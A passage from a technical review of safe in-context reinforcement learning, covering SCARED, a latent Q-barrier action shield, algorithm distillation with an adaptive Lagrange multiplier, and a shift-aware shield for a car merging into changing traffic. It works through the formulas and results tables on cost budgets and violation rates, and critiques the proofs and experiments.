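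The robot that drives fast until its first fall exceeds a budget of 9% by 0.55, 0.17 and 0.03 in its first three deliveries on ice. Its later deliveries are within budget but can't offset the first three. The multiplier λ rises in proportion to how far the worst episode exceeds the budget, and falls if even that episode is under budget. Peng and colleagues also ignored negative costs when training language models, but their λ could never fall.

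In optimisation theory, this is called an exact penalty. Once λ is large enough, the best policy for L also solves the constrained problem, so λ doesn't have to keep growing. Moeini and colleagues prove that, assuming strong duality, every fixed point of the procedure is an optimal policy, but they don't prove that training reaches one.

The network also receives the remaining budget as an input, and the budget varies during training, so an operator can choose a new budget without retraining.

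#### Tests with hidden hazards

The simplest test is a dark room, a grid of 9 × 9 cells with a hidden goal and 25 hidden hazards. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a cost of 1 for each step on a hazard. It senses only its own position, so it can locate a hazard only by stepping on it. Hazards fill about 31% of the cells, so without better information, an agent with a cost budget of 1 can try about three unfamiliar cells per episode.

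Two simulated robots, a point and a car, face the same problem on a continuous floor, without distance sensors. In two further tasks, simulated walking robots called HalfCheetah and Ant must stay within a speed limit they can't observe.

In the dark room and the two driving tasks, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during training and mostly near the edges during testing. In the dark room, a cell four squares from the centre had about a seventh of the centre's weight in training and about seven times the centre's weight in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that training and test layouts become completely distinct as this preference grows stronger, but the layouts still overlap at the strength they used. The walking robots were tested with new speed limits from the same range as in training.

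In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the history grew. Two competing methods that retrained their weights on each new task did not learn to behave safely, which suggests that keeping the history matters more than updating the weights.

Larger budgets led to higher returns. The highest cost of any episode in a run closely followed the chosen budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. These results are averages over test tasks, so costs on some tasks could have been much higher. Moeini and colleagues also plot the cost of each episode, but they average over budgets from 1 to 10 in the dark room and 10 to 50 in the driving tasks, so the plots don't show how often the first episode exceeded a small budget.

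### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's network is free to ignore the remaining budget when it chooses an action. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that checks each action. An encoder compresses the history and the present state into a list of numbers. From this list, four cost critics predict how much cost the rest of the episode will bring after each candidate action. The shield takes the highest of the four predictions, Q(a), and compares it with the remaining budget B:

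weight(a) = π(a) · exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B))

The shield then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy chooses between two actions. The first has a probability of 70% and a predicted cost of 4, and the second has a probability of 30% and a predicted cost of 1.5. The shield multiplies the first action's weight by e⁻², or 0.135, which reduces its probability to 24% after rescaling. With a remaining budget of 4 or more, the probabilities would stay the same.

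For robots with continuous actions, the shield draws eight candidate actions from the policy. During deployment, it also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, so it allows some actions that are predicted to exceed the actual budget.

#### What the proof covers

An action's margin is B − Q(a), the budget that should remain at the end of the episode. Kwon and colleagues prove that, after any action, the best margin available at the next step is at least that action's margin minus two errors. The first is how far the critic's estimate fell below the cost just incurred plus the predicted future cost. The second is the effect of errors in predicting the next encoded state.

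The proof doesn't limit actual harm, because nothing guarantees that these errors are small. The shield can also pick an action with a negative margin. While some budget remained, this happened on less than 3% of decisions in four of the tasks but on 22.5% in HalfCheetah. In that task, about a fifth of decisions had no candidate that passed the check, and drawing 16 candidates instead of 8 didn't help.

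#### Results in five environments

The table shows how the shield changed SCARED's results, averaged over a range of budgets and all episodes:

| Task | Total return | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The shield improved both measures in four tasks. In HalfCheetah it was too cautious, probably because its predictions were least accurate there. The average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. Kwon and colleagues' test is weaker than SCARED's because it requires only the average cost over all episodes to stay within budget. As with the robot on ice, low costs in later episodes can offset a high cost in the first.

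In a separate test, the shield increased the point's cost in the first two episodes and the car's cost in the first. From then on, it reduced the cost by 25.3% for the point and 19.7% for the car. If the two tests are comparable, the shield added roughly 7 or 8 units to the car's cost in the first episode, nearly as much as it removed over the next 14. Returns were also higher in the early episodes, so the shielded agent probably explored more boldly before the critics had any evidence of where the hazards were.

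A test in the dark room separated the effect of the shield from that of the extra training for its critics and encoder. The extra training alone raised the return from 0.63 to 0.81, but it also raised the average cost from 1.66 to 2.00. Adding the shield raised the return to 0.90 and reduced the cost to 0.92.

#### When the history gets too long

More experience doesn't always make the agent safer. In the dark room, Kwon and colleagues compared networks trained on histories of 300 and 1,500 steps, or about 10 and 50 episodes:

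| Training history | Cost, episode 10 | Cost, episode 50 | Return, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 1.15 | 4.66 | 0.53 |
| 1,500 steps | 2.38 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The network trained on short histories was safer at first but became much less safe once its history grew longer than any in training.

Dropping old history doesn't fully solve the problem. The point and the car had trained on histories of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes and let them read only the latest 1,500 steps. The point's cost still rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. The car's return fell from 0.91 to 0.05, so it had almost stopped reaching the goal. An operator could erase the history every 20 episodes, but the agent would then have to find the hazards again.

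### Learning from logged histories

SCARED and its shield learn by acting in training environments, which requires a simulator or a place where violations do little harm. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a network entirely on logged histories to predict each of a teacher's actions from the history before it. If the teacher improves from episode to episode, the network can learn to improve in the same way on a new task.

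An earlier version used logs recorded while a Lagrangian algorithm trained. That version rarely reached the goal with the car and earned negative returns with both walking robots. The new teacher is a program written to show the desired behaviour. It first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, exploring more when more budget remains, and then exploits what it has found. In the walking tasks, it speeds up every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost, then returns to the last speed that incurred none.

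The teacher's decisions depend only on information that the network also receives. This avoids the bias that arises in a human operator's logs when the operator sees ice and slows down but the log doesn't record the ice.

The teacher's budget varied between histories so that the network could learn how to act under a small budget. In the dark room, this raised the network's return and reduced its average cost by about 0.8 compared with training on a single large budget. But in three of the five environments, varying the budget did not improve both return and cost for both versions of the method.

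#### A multiplier that adapts in use

Kwon and colleagues also propose A-Lag, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier while the agent is in use. A small addition to the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, ĉ(a), and A-Lag changes the action probabilities to:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

The multiplier starts at zero. After each episode, A-Lag adds the following to it and keeps the result between 0 and λ_max:

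λ_max · (episode cost − budget)/(largest training budget)

For the point, λ_max is 30 and the largest training budget is 50. If the budget is 20 and the first episode has a cost of 45, λ becomes 30 × 25/50 = 15. If the second episode has a cost of 10, λ falls to 9.

The table compares the network with and without A-Lag. Excess cost is the average of max(0, cost − budget) over all episodes. The dark room here has 13 × 13 cells and 50 hazards. It is larger than SCARED's, so the costs aren't comparable with those above.

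| Task | Mean cost, without → with | Episodes over budget | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
| Point | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.20 → 3.88 |
| Car | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% | 5.84 → 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% | 2.46 → 1.99 |
| Ant | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% | 2.17 → 2.23 |

Violations can be frequent even when the mean cost is low. The car went over budget in about one episode in six, although its mean cost was 11.80 and its budgets ranged from 10 to 50. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag reduced the mean cost, but violations became more common. In Ant, it halved the number of violations, but each was about twice as large.

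Returns usually fell along with costs, by 5% to 7% in the dark room and the two driving tasks and by 18% in Ant. The multiplier doesn't explain the lower cost in Ant. The comparison uses two separately trained networks, and A-Lag's had a mean cost of only 3.54 with the multiplier fixed at zero. The multiplier raised that cost to 4.08.

This can happen even though Kwon and colleagues prove that a larger λ never increases the expected predicted cost for a given history. The prediction covers only the next step, so A-Lag can favour an action that has a low cost now but leads to a high-cost state later. Kwon and colleagues did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or its shield.

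### Protecting the first episode

A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment. λ is zero in the first episode, so A-Lag adds no protection when the network has the least information about the task.

Starting with a multiplier above zero would help if the predictions were accurate. Kwon and colleagues tested fixed multipliers chosen on the training tasks. Over all episodes, violations were more frequent with the fixed multiplier than with the adaptive one in three environments, equally frequent in the point environment, and slightly less frequent in Ant (17.4% versus 18.4%). Because the fixed values were small in most environments, these tests don't settle whether a stronger penalty in the first episode alone would be worthwhile.

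Another option is to give the first episodes a smaller budget and raise it as the agent gathers evidence. SCARED could do this without retraining because it receives the budget as an input, but all three papers use the same starting budget for every episode of a run. A smaller budget slows learning if the agent can discover hazards only by using up some of the budget. The robot has the same problem, because it learns almost nothing about ice by driving slowly.

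An agent can avoid this conflict by running an experiment that is safe in every context, such as Baumann and Schön's test of the pendulum or a brief spin of the robot's wheels. The dark room has no such experiment, so the agent must take some risk there unless it stays where it is.

### When the context changes during use

When the context changes, the agent's old history can become misleading, and the agent can face the same early risk again. Tomashevskiy studies a car merging into changing traffic and asks whether the agent can adapt quickly enough to stay safe. Unlike agents that use the in-context methods, this one keeps updating its weights.

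At each step, the program does the following:

1. It summarises recent transitions as a list of numbers that represents the traffic regime.
2. It forecasts this list ten updates ahead.
3. It calculates the distance A between the present and forecast lists.
4. It compares A with a threshold C, which comes from past shifts after which the agent returned to an acceptable violation rate within 1,000 steps.
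5. If A is greater than C, it lowers the risk limit for actions by an amount proportional to A/C − 1.

A shield replaces any action over the limit with the least risky permitted one. If no action is permitted, it uses a cautious fallback. The program can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions when A exceeds C.

The threshold C has a weakness because it is a high quantile of only the shifts from which the agent recovered. Suppose the agent recovered from all 100 small shifts it met but from only 20 of 200 large ones. Large shifts then make up a sixth of the recoveries, so the 90th percentile is a large shift, even though the agent fails to recover from 90% of large shifts.

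#### A bound on the risk after a shift

Tomashevskiy also gives a bound on the probability of a violation after the context changes:

P(violation) ≤ α + L · δ

Here α is the violation probability in the old context, δ is the size of the shift, and L is the maximum rate at which risk can rise as the shift grows. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities and safety costs change gradually with the context. The paper only sketches the proof.

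Suppose the robot's context is the friction coefficient, which falls from 0.7 on a dry floor to 0.1 on ice. The probability of a fall at the fast speed rises from 0.001 to 0.05. If the probability rises evenly as friction falls, L is 0.049/0.6, or about 0.08, and the bound is exact on ice. But if the whole increase happens between friction values of 0.2 and 0.1, L has to be 0.49. The bound for a floor with a friction of 0.4 is then 0.001 + 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.15, although the true probability there is still 0.001.

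The bound also treats every shift as a possible danger, even one from ice to a dry floor. In the bound, δ is the size of the true shift, but the program measures distances between learned summaries. It also has no estimate of L. The bound therefore explains why large shifts deserve caution, but the program can't use it to calculate how much risk it is taking.

#### Results in changing traffic

Each version of the agent trained for 20,000 steps, with ten runs per version. The table gives the average violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change of traffic regime, the rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it, and the highest rate over any 1,000 steps:

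| Version | First 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps later | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Both versions with a shield had fewer violations than the unprotected agent on all three measures. The combination did best in the first 1,000 steps, but its lead over the shield alone is within the margin of error. The shield alone did better on the other two measures.

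These figures are weak evidence about recovery from a single change. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. This is probably why the unprotected agent's early and late rates are almost the same. With such rapid random switching, the current regime is also nearly useless for predicting the one ten steps later, so the improvement may come mostly from blocking risky actions in general rather than from forecasting changes. Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the car performed its task, so it is unclear how much driving performance the agent gave up to lower its violation rates.
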